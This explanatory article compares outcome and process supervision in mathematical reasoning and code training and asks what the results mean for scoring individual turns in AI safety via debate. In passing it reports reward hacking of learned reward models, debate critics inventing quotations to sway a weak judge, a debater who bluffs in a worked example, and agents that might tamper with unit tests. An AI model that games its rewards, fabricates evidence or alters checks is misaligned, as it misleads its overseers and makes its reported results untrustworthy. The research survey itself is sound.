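# Outcome and process supervision of reasoning as a precedent for judging individual debate turns

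## What are outcome supervision, process supervision and a score for a debate turn?

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems to answer questions that people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. People can often tell whether a robot has done a backflip even if they couldn't steer it through one, but some answers contain flaws too subtle for a judge to spot alone. A second model that is rewarded for exposing those flaws might help.

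In the debate game, both debaters see the question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

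"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. The first debater answers Alaska and the second answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. The first debater then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion can flip after every statement, but only the final opinion counts.

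To train the debaters, Irving and colleagues suggest self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which one model plays both sides so that its opponent improves as fast as it does. A later theory paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), also assumes that the two models learn by self-play to win a zero-sum game. Recent experiments often use an asymmetric version in which a proposer offers a solution, a critic argues against it, and a weaker language model judges.

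Debate training normally rewards debaters based only on the verdict, the judge's decision at the end. A debater who makes one excellent turn and one terrible one gets a single score for both. People who train models to solve mathematics problems had the same problem earlier, and some of them began scoring each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Can their results help us decide whether to score individual debate turns?

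### One reward for many decisions

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action given the situation so far, and a reward is a number that measures how well things went. Training samples many attempts and adjusts the policy so that actions from well-rewarded attempts become more likely. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treat each line of a written solution as one action, chosen given the problem and the lines already written. In a debate, the natural action is a turn (one uninterrupted contribution by one debater), and the situation is the question plus the transcript so far.

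Write an attempt as a sequence of situations and actions, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ), with one reward R(τ) at the end. The simplest learning rule changes the policy π in the direction

R(τ) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(aₙ | sₙ)].

Each term in the bracket makes one action more likely, and the same R(τ) multiplies all of them. Practical versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of other attempts at the same problem, but common ones still give every action in an attempt the same number. This works eventually, because a helpful step appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but it takes many samples for the step's good effect to stand out from the noise.

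Working out which actions caused the result is called the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem in language models, reports that a model's solution runs from about 500 tokens (word fragments) for an easy mathematics problem to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. It also notes that agents that browse the web or edit code may take a hundred turns or more, and that a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a 2025 survey, finds that in training over many turns, a reward at the end typically gives too much credit to the last step or too little to the early decisions that mattered.

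Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most sampled solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so knowing only that a solution failed helps the learner little, because it still has to find where the solution went wrong.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends only on the final result, such as whether the final answer is correct. Process supervision is feedback for each intermediate step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, state the difference as a difference in what the training data contain:

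- outcome supervision: (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₙ, aₙ, R)
- process supervision: (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, sₙ, aₙ, rₙ)

In their model, the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, and outcome supervision reveals only the total. A reward given only at the last step fits the same formula, with rₙ = R and every other step reward equal to zero.

In real tasks, a program that checks final answers returns a single number, 1 or 0, which isn't broken down by step. Anyone who wants step rewards has to decide what they should measure and how to produce them. One option is to keep the final reward R and add the step rewards to it, so that training maximises R + α(r₁ + … + rₙ), where α sets how much the steps count. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) build their method on an objective of this kind in *Rewarding Progress*.

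The scores usually come from a second model. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels to predict whether a solution is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), for a question q and a solution x made of steps x₁, x₂ and so on:

- ORM: p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is correct
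- PRM: pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ), the probability that step t is correct, given the steps before it

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the PRM's step probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is right. A single doubtful step can therefore give a whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a product of about 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the product falls to about 0.25.

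The two kinds of model are easy to confuse, despite their different formulas, because an ORM can also score every step. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues train does this. They label each step by whether the finished solution reached the right answer, so the score for a partial solution estimates the chance that it will end in the right answer. A score for each step therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the steps. Jia and colleagues likewise use the two names for kinds of reward model, regardless of the data used to train the model.

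Lightman and colleagues use the supervision only to train a reward model, which they test by having it choose among sampled solutions. Uesato and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions. This second use matters more for debate, because the aim is to change how the debaters argue.

### Correct, useful or convincing

A score for a step can measure at least three different things. The most obvious is whether the step is correct. A solution with a correct final answer can still contain a wrong step, which is called a trace error. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12, the right answer.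 Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the wrong step.

A score can also measure progress, meaning whether the step raises the chance of final success. This needs the idea of the value of a prefix: the expected final reward when a given policy continues from a partial solution. Setlur and colleagues score a step by the change it makes,

A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ),

where V(sₜ) is the value before the step and Q(sₜ, aₜ) the value after it. Reinforcement learning calls this difference the advantage. A line that merely restates the question is correct and makes no progress. The result also depends on who does the continuing. A very strong solver can recover from almost anything, so under its continuations good and bad steps alike score close to zero.

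Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that process reward models (PRMs) should be kept distinct from value models. They say a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts future success. Those predictions can mislead because a solver may reach a right answer from a wrong step or a wrong answer from a right one.

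Human labels also reflect both whether a step is correct and whether it helps reach the solution. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step positive only if it was correct and moved the solution forward; a correct step that made no progress was neutral. Uesato and colleagues asked labellers to mark the first "major mistake", which could be a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution.

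A step can also be persuasive, meaning that it makes the evaluator think better of the solution. In mathematics, this shows up as a weakness of the reward model. Lightman and colleagues call a solution convincing if their best current PRM rates it highly. They deliberately sent their labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. A confident tone has no effect on a program that compares final answers. But a debate is decided by the judge, so a debater's chance of success is the chance of having persuaded the judge by the time the debate stops.

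A persuasive argument can be false. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics facing a deliberately weakened judge learned to invent quotations from the solution they were attacking, and that the judge was easily swayed. Zhang warns more generally that predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution are different quantities, and that researchers should stop combining them into one unspecified number called credit.

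### A four-turn debate about a flawed proof

The claim that every whole number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24 is false, since 12 is a counterexample. In a debate about this claim, a proposer offers a proof and a critic attacks it. The judge can check a division but doesn't know the relevant theorem. The judge votes several times, and the proposer's reward is the share of votes for the proof, while the critic gets the remaining share.

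The proposer first argues that because 4 and 6 both divide the number, 4 × 6 = 24 divides it too. The critic replies that this inference needs divisors with no common factor, that 4 and 6 are both even, and that the proposer should name the smallest positive number that both divide. The judge can't follow the point about factors and dismisses it, but the proposer must now name a number. The honest answer, 12, would lose immediately, so the proposer says 24. The judge sees that 24 is divisible by 4, 6 and 24, and is impressed. The critic then points out that 12 is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24.

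The numbers below are invented. "Expected share" is the value of the prefix for the speaker, before and after the turn. "Share if stopped" is the share of votes the speaker would get if the debate ended there.

| Turn | Is it true? | Speaker's expected share | Speaker's share if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposer multiplies 4 by 6 | No | 0.45 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| 2. Critic objects and asks for a number | Yes | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
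| 3. Proposer names 24 | No | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.75 → 0.90 |
| 4. Critic names 12 | Yes | 0.70 → 0.95 | 0.10 → 0.95 |

The first turn is false and persuasive, and it slightly hurts the proposer's prospects because critics often find the flaw. The second turn is true and greatly helps the critic, yet a score based on the judge's immediate reaction would give it nothing. The third turn is a lie, but a progress score rewards it because bluffing was the proposer's best remaining option. Only the last turn scores well on all three measures.

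The verdict gives the proposer 0.05 for each of its turns and the critic 0.95 for each of its own. These scores happen to match the truth column, but they won't always. Suppose that in three debates out of ten, the critic only repeats the rule about common factors in the last turn. In those debates, the judge gives the proposer 0.90, and training reinforces both of the proposer's false turns and discourages the critic's true ones.

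### What debate training rewards now

The experiments of Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, follow this pattern. A weaker model judges each debate eight times. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. In the version with a rebuttal, the proposer's rebuttal gets the same reward as the original solution. The only feedback on individual turns is a penalty for bad formatting and for overlong critiques or rebuttals.

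Their training procedure does make credit assignment slightly more precise. It picks one turn at random, holds everything before it fixed, samples several alternatives for that turn, and plays each one out to a verdict. It updates the policy only on that turn. This lets the learner compare different critiques of the same solution, but the reward still comes from the verdict, and nobody assesses the critiques individually.

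Mathematics is a plausible precedent for debate because the formal problem looks the same. Uesato and colleagues note that the choice between supervising outcomes and supervising process arises for any sequence of actions, and that they speak of reasoning steps only because their task contains no other kind of action. They also expected outcome supervision to work unusually well in mathematics, because a wrong step in a word problem usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas in other settings a model may earn a high rating by manipulating the evaluator.

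Irving and colleagues had already considered a variant of debate in which a new pair of debaters speaks at each step and the judge picks a winner from each pair, so that no debater has a motive to defend an earlier debater's lie. They worried that the judge might find this much harder than judging the debate as a whole. For example, an amateur can easily say who won a game of Go but struggles to say which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the entire game.

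## Which kind of supervision worked better in mathematics?

Judging a single step in school mathematics is easier than judging a single move in Go, because a patient reader can check most steps with a calculator. Two early papers used this to compare step feedback with final-answer feedback, and their results seem to conflict. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that both kinds of feedback led to nearly the same number of right answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that step feedback was clearly better. Differences in how the two groups used the feedback explain much of the conflict.

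### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues worked with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They started every model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and varied the feedback. They trained the most process-based version to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. They gave the most outcome-based version five worked examples in its prompt and after that used only final answers as feedback. This model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program kept the ones that reached the right answer, and the model trained on those. They ran this cycle five times.

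At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the most common answer was taken as its final answer. The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and the imitation-trained model got 22.3% wrong. Weighting the votes by an ORM's scores reduced these error rates to 16.6% and 14.8%, respectively. A final answer takes one to four tokens to write, whereas a worked solution takes hundreds, so final answers seem the more efficient form of supervision if only right answers matter.

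The reasoning differed much more. For each model, raters read solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly and looked for trace errors. In the last column, the lower rate includes only solutions where both raters agreed there was an error, and the higher rate includes those where at least one rater found an error.

| Training | What chose among the 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
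|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| ORM scores, no imitation | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
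| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The paper's summary contrasts a trace error of 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers with 3.8% for the best process-based method. The raters disagreed so often that the ranges around these two figures overlap. But the table also includes a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers, and its trace error was only 3.7% once an ORM chose among its solutions. So training on final answers doesn't ruin the reasoning by itself, and it seems to matter a great deal whether the model ever learned from good reasoning.

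Training on an ORM's scores instead of the final answers also cut trace error, from 12.4% to 5.5%, although the ORM was trained without step labels. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to the ORM's predictions agreeing with human step labels more often than with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on. The predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels, which record whether the solution ended in the right answer, only 77% of the time. This can happen when a solution goes wrong in its sixth line, because the outcome labels mark the five good lines before it as failures too. An ORM that has learned to recognise good lines will disagree with those labels and agree with the human ones.

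They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the ORM to learn than working out the answer itself. They also warn that the same may not hold in other fields, because in mathematics wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

The effect of training is clearest when a model gets only one attempt at each problem. The imitator got 41.1% wrong. Further training on final answers reduced this to 35.0%, training on PRM scores to 34.4%, and training on ORM scores to 31.2%. In the PRM version, the model proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the PRM picked the best one, and the model continued from there. This is the paper's closest equivalent to scoring single debate turns, and its error rate was only 0.6 percentage points lower than that of training on final answers. In early experiments, choosing step by step at test time was also one to two percentage points worse than choosing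 among finished solutions. However, the PRM was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, so these results may be weak evidence about step scores in general.

Good reasoning also helped when the model could decline questions. When the imitator declined the 30% of questions on which the PRM was least confident, its error rate fell from 14.1% on all questions to 2.7% on the rest, roughly a fivefold reduction. The reduction was threefold for the model trained only on final answers, using its ORM. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence more accurately when correct answers are accompanied by sound steps.

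### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a much harder collection of competition problems, and asked the narrower question of which kind of reward model is better at finding a correct solution among many written by a model. They measured this with best-of-N, sampling N solutions to each problem and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. With N = 1,860 and 500 test problems, the PRM's choice was correct 78.2% of the time, the ORM's 72.4%, and the majority vote's 69.6%. The gap between the PRM and the ORM was 29 problems.

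OpenAI's summary of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), notes that the PRM's lead also grew with N. This is encouraging because a larger pool contains more right solutions but also more wrong ones that might fool the reward model.

The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so the 78.2% measures how well a PRM recognises good solutions, not what happens to a solver trained for thousands of steps to get high PRM scores.

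The comparison also wasn't entirely fair, because the two reward models differed in more than the type of label. The PRM learned from PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, which the team had deliberately filled with convincing wrong answers. The ORM learned from 100 ordinary samples per problem, a set about ten times as large that didn't overlap with the PRM's. Each was the best reward model of its kind that the team could build.

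So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, controlled version. They couldn't afford new human labels for every condition, so the large PRM stood in for the labellers. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- the large PRM's judgement of each step, up to the first mistake
- the large PRM's judgement of the whole solution, correct only if it found no mistake
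- a check of the final answer

Labelling each step worked best at every amount of data, measured by how often the solution chosen from 500 samples had the correct final answer. Labelling whole solutions came second, and supervision by checking final answers came last.

The two gaps have different causes. Whole-solution labels beat the final-answer check because the large PRM that produced them can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, while the final-answer check rewards it. The large PRM also produced the step labels, so their advantage over whole-solution labels must come from showing where the mistake was. Both kinds of label mark a correct solution as free of mistakes, but only step labels locate the first mistake in an incorrect one. This is the cleanest evidence in either paper that finer feedback helps a reward model learn, beyond the benefit of filtering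 out lucky answers.

The PRM's advantage also carried over to questions from recent science and mathematics exams that couldn't have been in the models' training data. With 100 solutions per question to choose from, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. On the calculus exam, the ORM (68.9%) did worse than the majority vote (80.0%), while the PRM reached 86.7%. That exam had only 45 questions, though.

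In AI safety, an "alignment tax" is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. OpenAI argued that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because it encourages reasoning that people endorse and also finds more right answers. The evidence that it finds more right answers comes entirely from using a process reward model (PRM) to select among a solver's solutions. A developer who trains the solver on PRM scores might still lose performance.

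### How the two results fit together

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the amount of process supervision used. In their controlled experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison made in the earlier paper. Process supervision did better when both used the same number of training solutions.

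The sizes of the earlier datasets support this. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on 1,560 labelled solutions and their ORM on nearly 700,000, with 96 samples for each of about 7,100 training problems. The fair comparison with the later experiment is between the two rows of the table where the same imitator used either an ORM or a PRM to choose its answer. The error rate was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Even a tie would be a good result for the PRM, given how few labels it had. But they built the PRM by training the ORM further, so it also benefited from the outcome labels.

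The later paper also used a more capable model and harder problems. Its authors doubt that the model's size was essential, because the small models in the controlled experiment also benefited from step labels.

The explanation based on scale seems right for reward models. It doesn't cover the comparison between 23.5% and 22.3%, which is between imitation and final-answer training and involves no reward model. It also leaves open whether a large, well-trained process reward model makes a good reward for reinforcement learning.

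### Using step scores to train a solver

Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*. They trained two small reward models, an ORM and a PRM, on PRM800K and used each to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Which one worked better depended on the dataset. On GSM8K, the best PRM reward raised accuracy by a relative 33%, while the ORM didn't help. On MATH, the ORM raised accuracy by a relative 18%, while PRM rewards lowered it.

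This result supports only limited conclusions. The solver was very weak. When the team trained it on problems from only one of the two datasets, it solved between 0.5% and 2.6% of the test problems. They also trained their ORM to predict whether a solution contained any wrong step, regardless of the final answer, so it wasn't an ORM in the usual sense.

Pan and colleagues merged the PRM's step scores into a single reward, given at the end of the solution. The merging method made a large difference. Using the average or the lowest score made the solver worse. The version that did best on GSM8K used the highest score, so one excellent step could earn the full reward. These results show that a PRM's scores can help or hurt as a training reward. But because the solver never received a separate reward for each step, the experiment doesn't test whether step rewards make credit assignment easier.

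In *DeepSeekMath*, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a way to do that. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a training method that samples a group of solutions to the same question and compares their rewards. In the outcome version, every token in solution i gets the same number,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each token in a right solution gets about +1.73, and each token in a wrong one gets about −0.58, even in steps that were good. If all 16 are wrong, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the process version, a PRM scores the end of each step, so the model can still learn when every answer is wrong. At the time, DeepSeek thought that a reward only at the end might not be enough for complex problems.

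### Why DeepSeek-R1 went back to final answers

A year later, DeepSeek trained its best-known reasoning model without a PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, a version trained only with automatic checks. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran test cases on a piece of code, and a second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

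DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, the correctness of a step is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned PRM invites reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task better), and retraining it to keep up takes computing power and complicates the whole procedure. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at reranking a model's best answers, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues, but judged the benefit too small for the extra computation in large-scale training.

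DeepSeek gives no figures for these reasons and says that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. The third reason also applies to ORMs. DeepSeek avoided every learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during long training. So R1 is strong evidence that a final-answer check is enough to produce a very good solver. It is weaker evidence that scoring outcomes is better than scoring steps, because switching from a PRM to an answer checker changes both when the reward comes and whether a program or a neural network computes it.

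Model size probably mattered as well. In *DeepSeek-R1*, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters didn't improve on AIME under the same kind of training, and their solutions grew longer and more repetitive. Only models with at least 32 billion parameters made large gains. Sparse rewards work when a model already solves a problem some of the time, which a weak model may rarely do.

R1-Zero's right answers came with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the released model, DeepSeek added a small reward for the share of words in the intended language. This was a crude reward on the reasoning itself, and it made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

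### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Later experiments came closer to changing one thing at a time. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model of half a billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO. RLVR (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards) uses rewards that a program can check. Their program computed the step reward without a PRM, by comparing each calculation in the model's solution with those in the reference solution and taking the share of steps that matched. Training on this reward alone gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for training on final answers alone.

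Mixing the two rewards did not combine their strengths. A 9:1 mixture of step reward to outcome reward reached 61.1%, an even mixture reached 57.4%, and a 1:9 mixture reached 49.3%, which is worse than outcome reward alone.

On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model, 56% for the original model and 60% for the nine-to-one mixture. These results conflict with the abstract's claim that step rewards also improved the reasoning. The step-trained model's solutions were also by far the longest, and they contained duplicated steps and contradictions. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because a reward for matching individual calculations doesn't require the calculations to fit together. Uesato and colleagues found the opposite with human solutions and human labels, so we shouldn't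 assume that every reward described as process-based will produce sound reasoning.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) ran a more realistic experiment in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adding a PRM's scores to a final-answer reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the hardest problems in MATH and took the scores from a fixed 7-billion-parameter PRM. They were concerned that PRMs often give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers. In one example, the model had to maximise a fraction in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. Each line of the solution looks reasonable, and the PRM gave it a score of 0.736.

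Their remedy was to subtract the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem, here 0.643, from each wrong solution's score. The flawed solution keeps a bonus of 0.093 for being a little better than the other failures. Right solutions keep their full scores. The total is

final advantage = outcome advantage + λ × adjusted PRM score,

where λ sets the weight of the PRM. The table gives accuracy on one attempt, averaged over ten runs.

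| Reward | Solutions per problem in training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 8 | 68.4% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 31.3% |
| Final answer | 16 | 69.7% | 52.0% | 18.8% | 32.0% |
| Final answer + unadjusted PRM score | 8 | 67.8% | 54.0% | 20.2% | 30.8% |
| Final answer + adjusted PRM score | 8 | 74.9% | 59.0% | 22.1% | 35.1% |

The unadjusted PRM score helped on two of these benchmarks and slightly hurt on the other two, while the adjusted score helped on all four. This is the best case so far for using a PRM in training, but some of the improvement may come from the adjustment also increasing the reward for a right answer, since wrong solutions now get an average bonus of zero while right ones keep theirs.

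The PRM was also several times larger than the model it trained, and the comparison leaves out most of the compute used to run it. When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter solver, the results were less consistent. The PRM version scored higher on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%). Perhaps a PRM helps most when it is more capable than the solver.

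As in the 2023 experiment with the tiny solver, the method merges the step scores into a single number for each solution. The team also tried giving each step its own reward. With four solutions per problem, that version scored 65.7% on MATH-500, while the main method scored 74.1%. The two versions differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that separate step rewards are worse. Still, the gains in this paper come from a better score for the whole solution, and the paper doesn't show that precise credit for single steps caused them.

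*PRIME* (2026) reports a related gain from rewarding a solver for the consistency of its reasoning as well as for its answer. A large language model checked each solution. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for a solver with 8 billion parameters and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. The paper's explanation is that checking only the answer also rewards lucky guesses. If this is right, reasoning and answers improved together, as they did when Uesato and colleagues trained on ORM scores.

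*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracked whether a model's written reasoning during RLVR actually led to its answer, and whether that reasoning would lead an outside reader to the same answer. It concludes that outcome rewards are not enough to ensure either. Trace error counts only visible mistakes, so a model could make none and still write reasoning that played no part in its answer.

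### What published training recipes reward

Most published training recipes start from an automatic check of the result. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on sparse outcome rewards, and that scores from process reward models are often noisy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that outcome rewards need few resources and scale well wherever a checker exists, while process rewards are denser but harder to collect and easier to hack. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make a task checkable by a program whenever possible. The companies behind the strongest closed models have published much less about their rewards, so this evidence comes mainly from open models and academic work.

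Even an answer checker makes mistakes. To compute the mathematics reward for the open model Skywork Open Reasoner 1, a program extracts the answer that follows the reasoning and compares it with the reference. The developers tested several existing checkers by hand, and *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two that too often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. The checker they preferred can still fail when a problem has several answers or an answer has unusual formatting. These errors are easier to find and fix than a PRM's, because someone can read the program.

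Researchers still use step scores, but now mostly as an addition to the outcome reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) presents learned reward models as a supplement to sparse outcome checks. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes process supervision is useful and looks for a way to add it to GRPO without losing the reliability of the answer check. *Stop Summation* (2025) notes that few projects had used PRMs successfully in reinforcement learning, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between how PRMs score solutions at test time and what training optimises.

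Proofs are an exception, because they have no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learns to write proofs using rewards from a trained verifier. The verifier checks each proof for flaws, and DeepSeek added a second check on whether the reported flaws are real. DeepSeek had rejected learned rewards for reasoning tasks when it trained R1, but it used one here, where no program could check the result.

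### Choosing a reward for a purpose

A PRM is probably the better choice for picking the best of many finished solutions, if it has enough step labels to learn from. A reliable answer check is the safer starting point for training a solver to give right answers. Adding PRM scores to that check can help, particularly when a small solver is paired with a larger PRM, but the experiments haven't isolated a benefit from crediting single steps.

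Checking the answer is not enough if the reasoning has to be correct too. Human solutions and learned judges of reasoning have both reduced trace errors, but the crude step-matching reward seems to have made the reasoning worse. Uesato and colleagues proposed using outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback otherwise. That rule of thumb still fits these results fairly well.

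## What happened in coding and multi-step agent tasks?

Programming nearly has the reliable measure of success that Uesato and colleagues wanted. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so a developer with a set of tests can score any number of programs without human labels. The usual reward is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. This reward is reliable only when the tests are complete and their expected outputs are right, as *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) notes.

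What counts as a step is less obvious in code than in mathematics. It could be a line, a block, a full revision of the program or, for an agent working in a large codebase, a single command or file edit. Unlike a partial mathematical argument, a partial program can be tested by running code. A model can complete the program in several ways and run the results, or write a rough version of the whole program and run that.

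In mathematics, step rewards are useful partly because they catch right answers reached by bad reasoning. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, consider such errors less of a concern in code, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests. They want step rewards mainly for cases where all of a model's programs fail, which leaves the model nothing to learn from in the test results.

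### How tests can reward the wrong program

A wrong program can still pass if the tests leave out the inputs on which it fails. Tests that check only outputs also miss other faults. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, give the example of a sorting program that passes every test but is much slower than necessary. An agent that can run commands might also tamper with the tests. *What Broke & Why* describes training on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from GitHub projects, with the projects' own tests as the reward. It advises developers to filter the agent's commands so that it can't sabotage the test setup.

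Partial credit rewards a program for the share of tests it passes, whereas an all-or nothing reward requires it to pass every test. Partial credit is still outcome supervision, since it depends only on the finished program, but it can rank programs even when every one in a group fails at least one test. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards across three models and two training algorithms, and partial credit brought no reliable gain. With one attempt per problem, one model scored 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward, while another scored 44.2% and 46.4%, respectively. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward was ahead by about two points in all four comparisons.

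They trace this to programs that pass many tests but take the wrong approach. One task is to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid into an enormous number and divided it by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but had a bug and passed fewer tests, so it received less partial credit.

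To see how common this was, they took 392 tasks on which no sampled program passed every test, and had a language model sort the failed programs into those that were nearly right and those that were on the wrong track. In 57% of the tasks, partial credit encouraged at least one program on the wrong track and discouraged at least one that was nearly right.

### Scoring lines and scoring whole programs

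Dai and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, trained a PRM to score each line of a program. To label its training data, they cut a program off after a given line and had the code-writing model finish it up to 20 times. If any completion passed every test, they labeled the lines so far as correct.

They then used the PRM in two ways. First, they added its line scores to the test reward, with ten times more weight when the program failed the tests than when it passed. Second, they used the PRM as the starting point for the value model that their algorithm also trains, without changing the reward. The table shows the percentage of problems that two models of similar size solved on one attempt.

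| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Doubao-Lite: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tests only) | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Value model only | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Line rewards only | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

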